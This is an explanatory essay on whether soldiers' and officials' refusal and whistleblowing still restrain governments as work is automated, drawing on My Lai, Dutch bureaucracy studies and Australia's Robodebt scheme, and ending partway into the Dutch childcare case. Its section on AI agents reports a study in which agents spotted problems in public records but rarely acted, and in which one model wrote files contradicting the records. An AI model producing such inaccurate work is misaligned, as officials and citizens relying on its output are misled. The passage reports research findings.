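# Whether refusal and whistleblowing still restrain governments that automate their work

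## How refusal and reporting restrain a government

Governments rely on soldiers, police officers, analysts and clerks to carry out their decisions, so rulers have to keep these people willing. Some refuse to do what they regard as unlawful or seriously wrong. Others report what they or their colleagues have done. Neither refusal nor reporting needs an election or a court to trigger it, and both can restrain a dictatorship as well as a democracy. Governments now hand a growing share of the work to software, including artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the question of how much restraint remains when few people, or none, have to agree. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve human interests partly because they depend on staff who can question or refuse orders, and that AI could end that dependence.

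Refusal means declining to carry out an order or task, openly or by quiet delay, because it is unlawful or seriously wrong. A conscript who aims over the heads of a crowd is refusing, and so is a clerk who deliberately leaves a file at the bottom of the pile. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing seen from inside an organisation to someone able to act on it, within the organisation or outside it, so an official who only complains to a spouse about a corrupt contract is not a whistleblower.

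Refusal and reporting depend on the same steps, and either can fail at any of them. A person first has to learn of the order and what it will do, but a gunner who receives only map coordinates may never learn what the shells will hit. The person then has to judge the order, which takes some grasp of the rules as well as the facts, and be willing to risk court-martial, dismissal or the contempt of colleagues. The result still depends on how others respond. A commander may drop the order or find a replacement, and an inspector may open a case or suppress it. A refusal can stop an act before it happens if nobody else steps in to do it, while a report needs only one person but usually comes afterwards.

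Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse some orders. A subordinate must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that is plainly illegal. *Just Follow Orders or Obey the Law?*, a late 2025 article in Katie Couric Media by Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes the American rules. US troops must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, and a superior's command is no defence for a crime. A court-martial can therefore punish a soldier for obeying an unlawful order or for disobeying a lawful one. Because soldiers are not lawyers, the "manifestly" standard covers cases that an ordinary person can recognise on the spot, such as torturing prisoners or shooting civilians. Much official wrongdoing is harder to recognise, because an unlawful benefit calculation or an improper database search can look like routine work.

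Three phrases describe how much of a role automation leaves to a person. With a person *in the loop*, the system cannot act until that person approves each action. A person *on the loop* can only watch and interrupt. With people *out of the loop*, nobody takes part. Someone in the loop can refuse by doing nothing, since the system waits for approval. With a person on the loop, the system proceeds unless that person interrupts it, so quiet delay, often the least dangerous way to refuse, no longer works. With people out of the loop, nobody has a task to decline, though somebody may still find out about an act and report it.

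### My Lai, 1968

On 16 March 1968 American infantrymen of C Company entered the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai, met no resistance, and killed at least 175 to 200 people, almost all of them women, children and old men. Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, a digest of the army's later inquiry, gives that count, which rests only on American witnesses. Army criminal investigators, working from a census of the hamlet, estimated 347 dead.

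Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter low over the hamlet with two crewmen, Lawrence Colburn and Glenn Andreotta. They spotted a ditch full of bodies with some people still alive among them. Thompson landed and asked a sergeant about helping the wounded. The sergeant replied that the only way to help them was to kill them, which Thompson took for a joke until his crew chief, as they flew off, saw a sergeant firing into the ditch. Later he landed again, near a bunker where villagers were hiding from approaching troops. One crew member's account, which Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, quote, has Thompson and a lieutenant "face to face, screaming at each other". Thompson told his crew to shoot the Americans if they opened fire, walked to the bunker and brought out some 12 to 16 people, whom another helicopter carried to safety. (Senator Cleland (1998), in *Tribute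 to Hugh Thompson, Lawrence Colburn, and Glenn Andreotta*, put the number saved at 11.)

Strictly speaking, Thompson intervened rather than refused, because nobody had ordered him to kill villagers. He also had advantages that a rifleman in C Company lacked. He could see the whole hamlet, he had an armed crew, and he belonged to an aviation battalion, outside the company's chain of command.

Shortly before noon Thompson reported the killings to his commander, Major Frederic Watke, and other aircrew confirmed them. Watke went to Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who was running the operation. Barker then ordered C Company to avoid unnecessary killing, apparently because of Thompson's report, but by then most of the victims were dead.

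From there the report went up the chain of command and became weaker at each level. That afternoon the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, cancelled an order that would have sent troops back to count the bodies. He then had Colonel Oran Henderson investigate. Henderson commanded the brigade responsible for the operation, had urged the troops to be aggressive the day before, and had flown over the area during the attack. He interviewed Thompson and, by his own account, asked 30 to 40 soldiers as a group whether they had witnessed any atrocities. His two-page report concluded that artillery and crossfire had accidentally killed 20 civilians, and it did not mention Thompson. A Vietnamese district chief had meanwhile passed on an allegation of more than 400 dead in one hamlet, but Henderson dismissed such claims as enemy propaganda.

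Many men in C Company and its sister company had committed no crime that day, but according to Digital History, no member of either company reported what had happened. C Company's commander told his men not to discuss it while an investigation was under way, and advised one of them not to write to his congressman. An army reporter and an army photographer had watched some of the killing, but the reporter wrote a false story and the photographer held back his pictures.

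Ronald Ridenhour, the soldier who reopened the matter, had not been at the massacre. He heard about it in Vietnam from friends who were present, as TIME recounted. While still serving, he tracked down witnesses and persuaded them to talk, according to The Ridenhour Prizes, an awards programme that bears his name. On 29 March 1969, by then a veteran back home, he sent their accounts to President Nixon, the defence secretary and members of Congress. A former member of the army inspector general's office, writing in American Heritage, says 23 members of Congress received the accounts and recalls that General William Westmoreland forwarded a copy with orders to investigate.

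By September 1969 the army had charged Lieutenant William Calley over the deaths of 109 civilians. ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969* records that he received a life sentence and was free after three and a half years. Years later, Thompson told an audience that he had received death threats and found mutilated animals on his doorstep, CBS News reported. In 1998 he received a medal for protecting the villagers.

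Thompson's report on My Lai had stronger evidence than Ridenhour's. Thompson had seen the killings himself and reported them within hours, and his colleagues backed him up, while Ridenhour had only second-hand accounts of events a year earlier. But Thompson's report stayed with officers who had reason to fear an honest inquiry. Ridenhour's went to dozens of people at once, many of them outside the army, so no single officer could suppress it. One case cannot prove that the recipient matters more than the evidence, though the different outcomes of these two reports are hard to explain any other way.

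### How often people refuse or report

Most people obey orders, including many who accept a duty to disobey unlawful ones. Carpenter and Santoso's article draws on a June 2025 survey of 818 active-duty US troops. Only 9 percent said they would obey any order, and UMass Amherst (2025) puts the share who understand the duty to disobey at 80 percent. But only a third to a half said they would refuse a specific order to torture prisoners, shoot or starve civilians, or use a nuclear weapon against a city. On the nuclear question, 69 percent of troops who were asked it first said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who had first thought about unlawful orders. These answers may not match what troops would do if given such an order, which Carpenter calls "a murkier question" in a column excerpted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

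A minority can still matter when an operation needs many people. Some of the troops described indirect ways to resist, such as asking questions, creating diversions or "becoming violently ill". Katie Couric Media's article also cites the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found from real cases that one soldier's disobedience makes it easier for others to disobey.

Large-scale refusal often accompanies the fall of a government and may help cause it. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth, examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. The paper counted security forces as defecting only when there were large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders. Such defections occurred in about 52 percent of the successful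 nonviolent campaigns. In the paper's statistical model, defection made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed.

The 46-fold figure is a relative risk ratio, which compares how many campaigns succeed for each one that fails, with and without defections, holding other factors constant. It does not mean that the probability of success rises 46-fold, which would be impossible from any baseline above about 2 percent. The estimate also comes from only 94 nonviolent campaigns, and the data probably miss movements that governments crushed early. The model does not track the order of events, so soldiers may have abandoned a regime because it was already losing, and Stephan and Chenoweth say that their design cannot establish cause. Nearly half of the nonviolent successes came without any such military breakdown. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in many of the European revolutions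 of 1989, civilians and bureaucrats may have shifted their loyalty when the security forces did not. Clerks may matter as much as soldiers, but the study did not measure their effect.

The best figures on reporting come from surveys of US federal employees. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites one from 1983 in which 69 percent of those who knew of misconduct did not report it. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) shows that 40 percent of those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity reported it to no one in 1992, and 35 percent in 2010. The familiar claim that most witnesses stay silent therefore fits the 1983 survey but not the later ones.

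Much of that later talk, however, was with supervisors and co-workers. In 2010 a third of witnesses told their immediate supervisor and about 36 percent told a co-worker. About 5 percent went to their agency's inspector general, under 2 percent to Congress and 0.6 percent to the news media. The shares for all recipients other than managers, colleagues, family and friends add up to 27 percent, which is an upper limit because some witnesses may have told more than one. Most witnesses therefore told no one outside their own management who could have acted. Most of what they had seen was waste, and they worked in a democracy with whistleblower laws. People who witness worse things under harsher governments have more to fear.

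About 36 percent of the employees whom others had identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisal or been threatened with it, a figure that barely changed between 1992 and 2010. These are the employees' own perceptions, and some of what they described would not legally count as retaliation. Still, when the board asked inspectors general what they would tell a loved one who was considering a disclosure, many said they would encourage it, and most added a warning. Confidence may have fallen since then. In a late 2025 survey by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, only 22.5 percent of 11,083 federal employees felt sure they could report a violation without retribution, although differences in method rule out a direct comparison with earlier official surveys.

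Employees say they stay silent more because they doubt a report will lead to action than because they are afraid. In 1983 the most common reason they gave for not reporting was that nothing would be done, and in 2010 employees still gave more weight to whether the agency would act than to what might happen to them. A government can therefore discourage reports just by ignoring them, without punishing anyone.

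### What a substitute would need

Probasco and Jang ask whether a drone above a future My Lai could do what Thompson did. The same question applies to any device, procedure or smaller group of people that replaces a large staff, and the answer depends on four conditions.

Any substitute for human refusal and reporting needs information about the act and what it does to people. A record alone does not guarantee this. By 8.40 on the morning of the My Lai massacre, C Company had reported 90 enemy dead, which counted murdered villagers as combatants. The substitute must also be able to tell an unlawful order from a harsh but legal one. Human judgement is unsteady on this point. Reminding surveyed troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

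It also needs the power to stop the act or expose it. The Vietnamese village chief who first alleged mass killings at My Lai had the essential facts within weeks, but he could not halt an American operation or make an American general investigate one. Finally, it must be independent of whoever gave the order. This will probably be the hardest condition to meet with software, because the government that wants the work done also buys the system, writes its instructions and decides who receives its alerts.

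## How automation moves discretion from clerks to system designers

A soldier usually has to refuse an order in front of someone, but an official in a benefits office can often refuse without anyone noticing, because the job comes with discretion, meaning room to decide how, or whether, a rule applies to a particular case. The political scientist Lipsky (1980) gave the classic account of this power in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. He used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and judges. Lipsky argued that their decisions in individual cases add up to the policy the public actually gets, whatever the legislature wrote.

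Close supervision does not remove this discretion. Welfare rules are too long and change too often for anyone to apply them all, and police officers could not make an arrest for every offence they see. Many cases also depend on facts that the rule-makers never foresaw. Managers have limited means of making staff comply, since civil service protections make dismissal slow and expensive.

### Quiet resistance

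In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, adopted a rule that let staff offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees disliked sending people to projects where those people did not want to live, and they wanted to protect the elderly white applicants they had traditionally favoured. According to Lipsky, they read the rule's exceptions very generously and told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Applications often went missing, so an employee could help someone by finding the right file. Managers of individual projects held back news of vacancies. The integration plan failed, partly for these reasons.

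Doctors at the hospitals of the Veterans Administration, the US agency for former soldiers, could treat outpatients only if they expected to admit them later. They bent the rule by listing patients for admissions that mostly never came. When the agency began to allow ordinary outpatient care, the pre-admission list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months. A New York law imposed a life sentence even on addicts who occasionally sold a dose of their own methadone medication. District Attorney Richard Kuh charged such people with lesser crimes instead.

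The doctors and Kuh resisted rules they thought harmed people, while the Boston staff obstructed desegregation. All of them could do this because they handled the cases themselves and their superiors could not recheck each one.

### Three kinds of agency

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis described how automation removes the person handling the case. They studied large agencies that decide thousands of cases under detailed law, such as those that pay student grants or collect fines, and left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way.

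In a street-level bureaucracy, case managers make the decisions and use computers only to help keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through electronic forms and decision trees that determine most of each decision in advance, leaving them little discretion. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases without an official. The remaining staff build and maintain the system, manage production, or handle citizens' questions and objections.

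Discretion now belongs mainly to the system's designers, who include legal specialists as well as programmers. They have to turn each vague term in a law into a definition that a computer can apply. If they misread a rule, the system gets every such case wrong, whereas a clerk would get one wrong at a time. The designers of the Dutch student finance system built in their own interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected.

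### One grant decision at each stage

Dutch student grants went through all three stages. Suppose a student's parents can afford to contribute but refuse, and the ministry wants officials to count the parents' money anyway.

Until the mid-1960s an official would have known the student, perhaps for years. Officials telephoned students to ask how they were doing and called the dean about their progress. They also judged whether parents were unwilling to pay, and a superior signed the decision. By the early 1980s a computer proposed the decision and the official pressed a button to accept it. From 1986 staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided alone. After a reorganisation that began around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the system got other data, such as income, from the tax authorities.

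The last two columns of this table are inferences from Bovens and Zouridis's account.

| Stage | Who or what decides | Who could refuse | Who could notice an injustice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street level, until the mid-1960s | An official, with a superior's signature | The official or the superior | The official, the superior or the dean |
| Moving to screen level, early 1980s | The computer proposes and an official accepts or rejects | The official | The official, from standardised information |
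| Screen level, from 1986 | The computer | Designers beforehand, objections staff afterwards | Staff typing in forms, objections staff |
| System level, after 1996 | The computer, using data from the student and other agencies | Designers beforehand, objections staff afterwards | Help desk and objections staff |

At first, every grant went through at least two people who could say no. By the end, an official looked at an ordinary grant only if the student objected. No official saw the cases of students who did not realise that the decision was wrong or who gave up on the paperwork.

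Speeding fines changed in a similar way. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the offence and a computer issued a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

### The proposed safeguards

Bovens and Zouridis thought software applied the law almost perfectly, but they worried about who would check the designers and what would happen to people with unusual circumstances. They wanted parliament to review how each new set of rules would become code before the rules took effect. Agencies would report on their systems and the links between them, and an audit office or a separate authority could inspect them. Hardship clauses would let officials depart from a rule that produced a plainly unjust result, and citizen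 panels would help refine the system. An agency could also promise that staff would review anyone's case on request. The public would be able to inspect the decision trees online.

These proposals replace some of what the clerk used to do. A hardship clause lets an official make exceptions again, but only after the citizen asks. Published decision trees let outsiders find a bad rule that no insider has challenged. But none of the proposals helps a designer who wants to refuse an unlawful instruction, or a help desk worker who notices the same injustice in call after call.

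Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) reported in *Automated Discretion* that computers made 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Agencies had also linked their systems, so that one agency's output became another's input. Even IT experts could not separate the decision rules in the two systems from the surrounding software, which had grown by additions over many years. This is a serious problem for the proposal to publish those rules. Some errors were also hard to undo, because staff could not delete a wrong code and could only attach a note marking it as inaccurate.

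The 2020 chapter also added data analysts to the people who hold discretion. These analysts search records for patterns and suggest whom an agency should investigate. Ministers and senior managers still have to approve new applications, so the formal chain of authority has not changed. But the chapter describes political control of IT specialists as still quite limited.

### Whether discretion really disappears

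Officials keep some discretion wherever they still feed information into the system. Zouridis and colleagues acknowledge that in complicated areas of law, staff can shape a result by choosing what to enter. They also cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that computers had concealed officials' discretion rather than moved it elsewhere. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, add that the monitoring system in that study recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used, so quiet resistance can survive that kind of monitoring.

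*Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) reports the most direct test, an autumn 2018 survey of inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Of the 549 inspectors who gave complete responses, 82 used INSPECT, a system that turned their observations into a verdict on whether a business had complied, sometimes with a fine attached. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

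INSPECT users felt they had slightly less discretion. Use of the system accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in inspectors' answers, and the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.069). Users also reported a more legalistic style, with more emphasis on rules and sanctions. They paid somewhat more attention to the views of colleagues and others, which the researchers had not expected, but this result was not significant at the 5 percent level either. Users and non-users did not differ significantly in how far they explained the rules or weighed a business's circumstances. The loss of perceived discretion did not explain the change in style.

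The survey is weak evidence about actual discretion. It measured perceived discretion with a single question, which asked whether the authority's intervention policy felt like a harness and did not mention the software. It was also taken at one point in time, so it cannot show that INSPECT caused the differences. The permission rule may matter more than the survey answers. Inspectors who wanted to spare a shopkeeper now had to ask a supervisor, so they could no longer refuse quietly.

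In some agencies, staff can still overrule software. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) reports that advisers in the Portuguese and Flemish employment services can reject an algorithm's estimate of who risks long-term unemployment. In Valencia, civil servants decide what to do with automated warnings about irregular public contracts. Goldsmith and Yang draw on this case, among others, to argue that AI redistributes discretion without abolishing it. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which child welfare workers rejected software's recommendations that they thought unsuited to a case, even when their agency pressured them to conform.

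In all these examples, though, a person still handles the case. Under an Australian plan that Considine and colleagues examined, an online system would have set obligations for jobseekers whom the government classed as ready for work, recorded whether they met them and applied demerit points that could trigger a penalty. These jobseekers would have had no adviser who could overrule the system. Where advisers remain, automation makes them easier to supervise. Managers can open their records at any time, which makes leniency riskier.

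### Language models and agents

The older systems applied rules that somebody had written, but large language models, which can judge a case from a written description, may make choices that no designer specified. Pokharel and colleagues had several models rank real households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. The rankings varied between runs and between models, and differed from the official vulnerability scores. They predicted caseworkers' decisions even less well than those scores, which were themselves poor predictors. A household's place in the queue could thus depend on which model the agency bought or which run it used. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

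AI agents take this shift further because they choose their own next steps. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models simulated files from public services, including a city budget round and a hospital's ward planning. The files contained problems for the agents to find, such as overdue reviews, gaps in the data and unfair shortfalls that an agent could see only by comparing documents. With open-ended instructions, agents read the records in 96.9 percent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 percent.

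The researchers then told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Nine of the models named at least one of the problems in 59 percent of runs but worked on one in only 3.1 percent. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on a problem in 87 percent of its runs, but in 35 percent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Most of the ten were small or older models, so the passivity may not last. The experiment shows that an agent can identify a problem in a file and then leave it alone, much as an indifferent clerk might, but it did not test refusal or whistleblowing.

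Kozachek and Srivastava point out that AI agents have discretion without a caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) argues that governing agents means monitoring a running process and intervening in it, whereas earlier systems called for checks on individual decisions.

### The case against officials' discretion

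Discretion can harm the people whose cases officials decide. Dutch officials gave female students smaller grants because they assumed that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for a degree. Bovens and Zouridis point out that software does not see how a student arrives. The tactics that defeated integration in Boston would also have been much harder to use if no employee had controlled the files.

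Some evidence suggests that automation makes treatment fairer. De Boer and Raaphorst cite several studies in which automated systems took less account of personal characteristics and reduced unequal outcomes. In one of them, Wenger and Wilkins found that automation improved women's outcomes in unemployment insurance. Bovens and Zouridis cite research which found that decisions were legally sounder when software fully supported them. Most errors arose where the software gave only partial support and officials trusted it too much, an example of automation bias.

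The benefit of automation depends on how simple the programme is. Digital Government Hub's *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* summarises a study of US unemployment insurance, which found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in complex ones. People whose circumstances fit the rules probably gain when a prejudiced clerk no longer decides their case, but people with unusual circumstances lose the help of a sympathetic one. When the rule itself is unjust, applying it consistently harms more people, as Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed.

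### What designers can see

Designers are well placed to stop an unlawful rule because they work on it before it affects anyone. But automation leaves fewer people with the chance to object. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes discretion that large numbers of street-level officials once shared as now concentrated in a relatively small number of designers and data analysts.

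System designers do not see the results of their rules as clerks do. Zouridis and colleagues write that the people who build and refine these systems "never see an individual case". At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a group of developers worked in a separate building from the main operation. A designer can recognize a rule that is unlawful on its face, but will find it much harder to foresee that a lawful-looking definition of income will ruin a particular family, and the staff who hear from that family do not write the code.

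When an agency buys its system, restrictive contracts can make it difficult for even its own staff to get information about the model, according to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026).

Data analysts could in principle notice wrongs that no clerk would. A clerk may see three odd refusals in a month and think nothing of them, while an analyst with the whole country's records could find that one rule had rejected thousands of eligible people. But somebody has to ask for that analysis, and the Dutch analysts in the 2020 chapter were looking for likely fraud, debts worth pursuing and taxpayers who needed little checking.

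## Internal dissent in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal both grew out of efforts to recover overpaid benefits and ended with governments compensating people they had wronged. In each country, officials warned their superiors of serious problems years before the government admitted them. Robodebt's online version came close to a system-level bureaucracy. In the Netherlands, software helped choose whom to investigate, but officials still decided what to reclaim.

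### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian welfare law bases each payment on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had only recipients' own reports of their earnings. The tax office had figures from employers, but an employer could report one total for a whole financial year. Income averaging divides that total evenly among the fortnights.

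Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in total, and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, receives $500 a fortnight in benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, and correctly declares no earnings. If her employer reported the $26,000 against the full year, averaging puts her earnings at $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also, for simplicity, that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. Earnings of $1,000 would reduce her benefit by $450, so the system calculates that she was overpaid by that amount in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefit. Although she owes nothing, she is given a debt of $5,850, which a 10 percent penalty raises to $6,435.

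Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many welfare recipients have irregular work. As early as 2014, Human Services found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released this figure in a government summary of the final report of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023.

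The department had compared tax and welfare records before, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post that reproduces the Royal Commission's overview, staff reviewed about 20,000 files each year, those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

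Robodebt removed most of those checks. The recipient had to disprove the tax office's figure, and if no acceptable evidence arrived, the system averaged the income and raised the debt. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The plan covered 866,857 mismatches from the first three financial years alone, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old rate. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some recipients needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

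### Warnings before the launch

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law, and its officials objected from the start. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director there, wrote that the department would not support the proposal because the law required fortnightly assessment (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). In December the department's lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The next month a more senior official, Andrew Whitecross, advised strongly against the plan, calling it inaccurate and probably unlawful.

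Human Services responded by changing how it described the plan. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible, removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from a draft briefing for Scott Morrison, then the social services minister. The version Morrison signed on 20 February 2015 still stated that the plan needed a change in the law. Less than two weeks later, a draft Cabinet proposal said it did not. The version that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March did not mention averaging and promised that the way the department assessed income would not change.

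According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summary, the Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Morrison had failed to ask the obvious question of why the legal problem had disappeared.

Some staff in Human Services also had doubts. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch that devised the scheme, objected in 2014 that nobody had tested it with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". According to Macdonald, Collins's director, Jayson Ryman, shared her reservations but felt he had no time to act on them. Collins later switched off part of the system without approval, but the scheme continued.

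Bad news also did not always reach the top of the department. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than the budget had assumed. Since the department averaged the income of people who did not respond, most debts might rest on a guess. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but according to an email from that November, it would not go to her. The Royal Commission thought either that Campbell had preferred to hear the results orally or that her staff had been afraid to deliver them.

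### Colleen Taylor's messages

Robodebt started in July 2015 with a manual version, in which compliance officers, including Colleen Taylor in Queensland, processed cases under the new rules. In early 2016 Taylor told her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act," she wrote. She then took her concerns to an assistant director and a director. The online system still went into full operation that September.

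By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly false debts. Campbell emailed her staff to say the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor knew this was wrong and wrote back to Campbell. The Canberra Times quotes her telling Campbell "you are being misled" and describing herself as a loyal employee who had only raised concerns internally. (The newspaper dates her message to February, while the government summary gives 25 January.) Senior officials met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced nothing would change.

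Taylor assumed that Campbell did not know. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had known since 2015 that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and had kept quiet because the minister wanted the savings. It also found that she had failed to engage with concerns raised by Taylor and another whistleblower. If Campbell already knew, Taylor's message could have worked only by making silence riskier for her, and a private email from a loyal employee posed little risk.

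Johnson (2023) reports that other front-line workers told the Royal Commission in submissions that they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal. The workers withheld their names because they feared repercussions. The head of the public service union told The Canberra Times that managers had ignored or silenced many of those who spoke up, and that some had received threats. The Royal Commission did not assume that the staff who gave evidence were typical.

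### Later warnings and the end of the scheme

In early January 2017 Campbell's stand-in asked the department's lawyers whether averaging was legal. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop preparing the answer, because it might reveal to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, that the scheme was unlawful.

The Ombudsman had just begun an investigation when officials from Social Services met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. The department then asked Anne Pulford, one of the lawyers responsible for that advice, for a new opinion. This time she wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that a colleague had pressured her and that she most likely knew the new opinion was wrong.

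When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for earlier advice, Social Services sent both opinions but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to meet its concerns. The Ombudsman accepted this. His April 2017 report criticised how the system worked but found that its rules reflected the law, and ministers cited the report for the next two years.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, had already held on 8 March 2017 that averaged income was too weak a basis for a debt. Human Services did not appeal. It followed the tribunal's directions in the cases it lost and kept using averaging in all the others. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn that someone had won. In July a tax office manager demanded an urgent assurance about how Human Services was using tax office data and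 asked the department to "cease and desist" until it gave one, but the data-matching continued.

Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted Robodebt's legality since early 2017. Her superiors turned down her first request for outside legal advice. After Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, published a critical article in 2018, a more senior official, Allyson Essex, agreed to seek the advice. The law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft that August, advising that the law did not permit income averaging to determine benefits. Lumley compiled a chronology and a folder of all the legal opinions, and followed up again in December. The department paid the firm's bill but never had the advice finalised. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summary, Essex told neither the minister nor the head of the department about the advice, and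 unlawful debts continued for more than a year.

Lawsuits by two recipients forced the government to confront whether averaging was legal. In February 2019 one of them, Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In March government solicitors advised that averaging had no legal basis in her circumstances. The same month Renée Leon, Campbell's successor, persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a section on legality from a follow-up report. Deanna Amato brought the second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and it closed the scheme the following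 June.

The Solicitor-General gave the government much the same advice as its own lawyers had almost five years earlier. But by 2019, two recipients had taken the question to court, and the government no longer had an arguable defence.

### Compensation and investigations

The government promised to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020 for a further $112 million, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another $475 million. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission. The Commission estimated that the scheme cost about $971 million and saved about $406 million, against a budgeted saving of $4.8 billion.

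The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) investigated 16 current and former officials. It found that 12 of them had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, including by misleading others and failing to take care. Only the four who were still public servants received penalties, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. SBS reported that Campbell and Leon were among the 12.

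The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided to take no action. Its inspector then found that the agency's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an outside lawyer reconsidered the decision. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials during work on the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

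The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. Corrupt conduct has a specific legal definition, so clearing them does not by itself overturn the Royal Commission's account of what they did. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions the two had made during the investigation.

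### The Dutch rule and the risk model

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance from Toeslagen, the benefits branch of the tax authority, and must later account for it. They also pay part of the bill themselves. For years Toeslagen applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which parents who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the entire year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents could prove only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. Toeslagen would reclaim the whole €10,000, rather than the few hundred euros due under a proportionate rule.

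The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. An official who refused to apply it before then would therefore have been defying the court as well as management. An order to apply the rule would not have counted as manifestly unlawful, since the country's senior judges thought the rule lawful.

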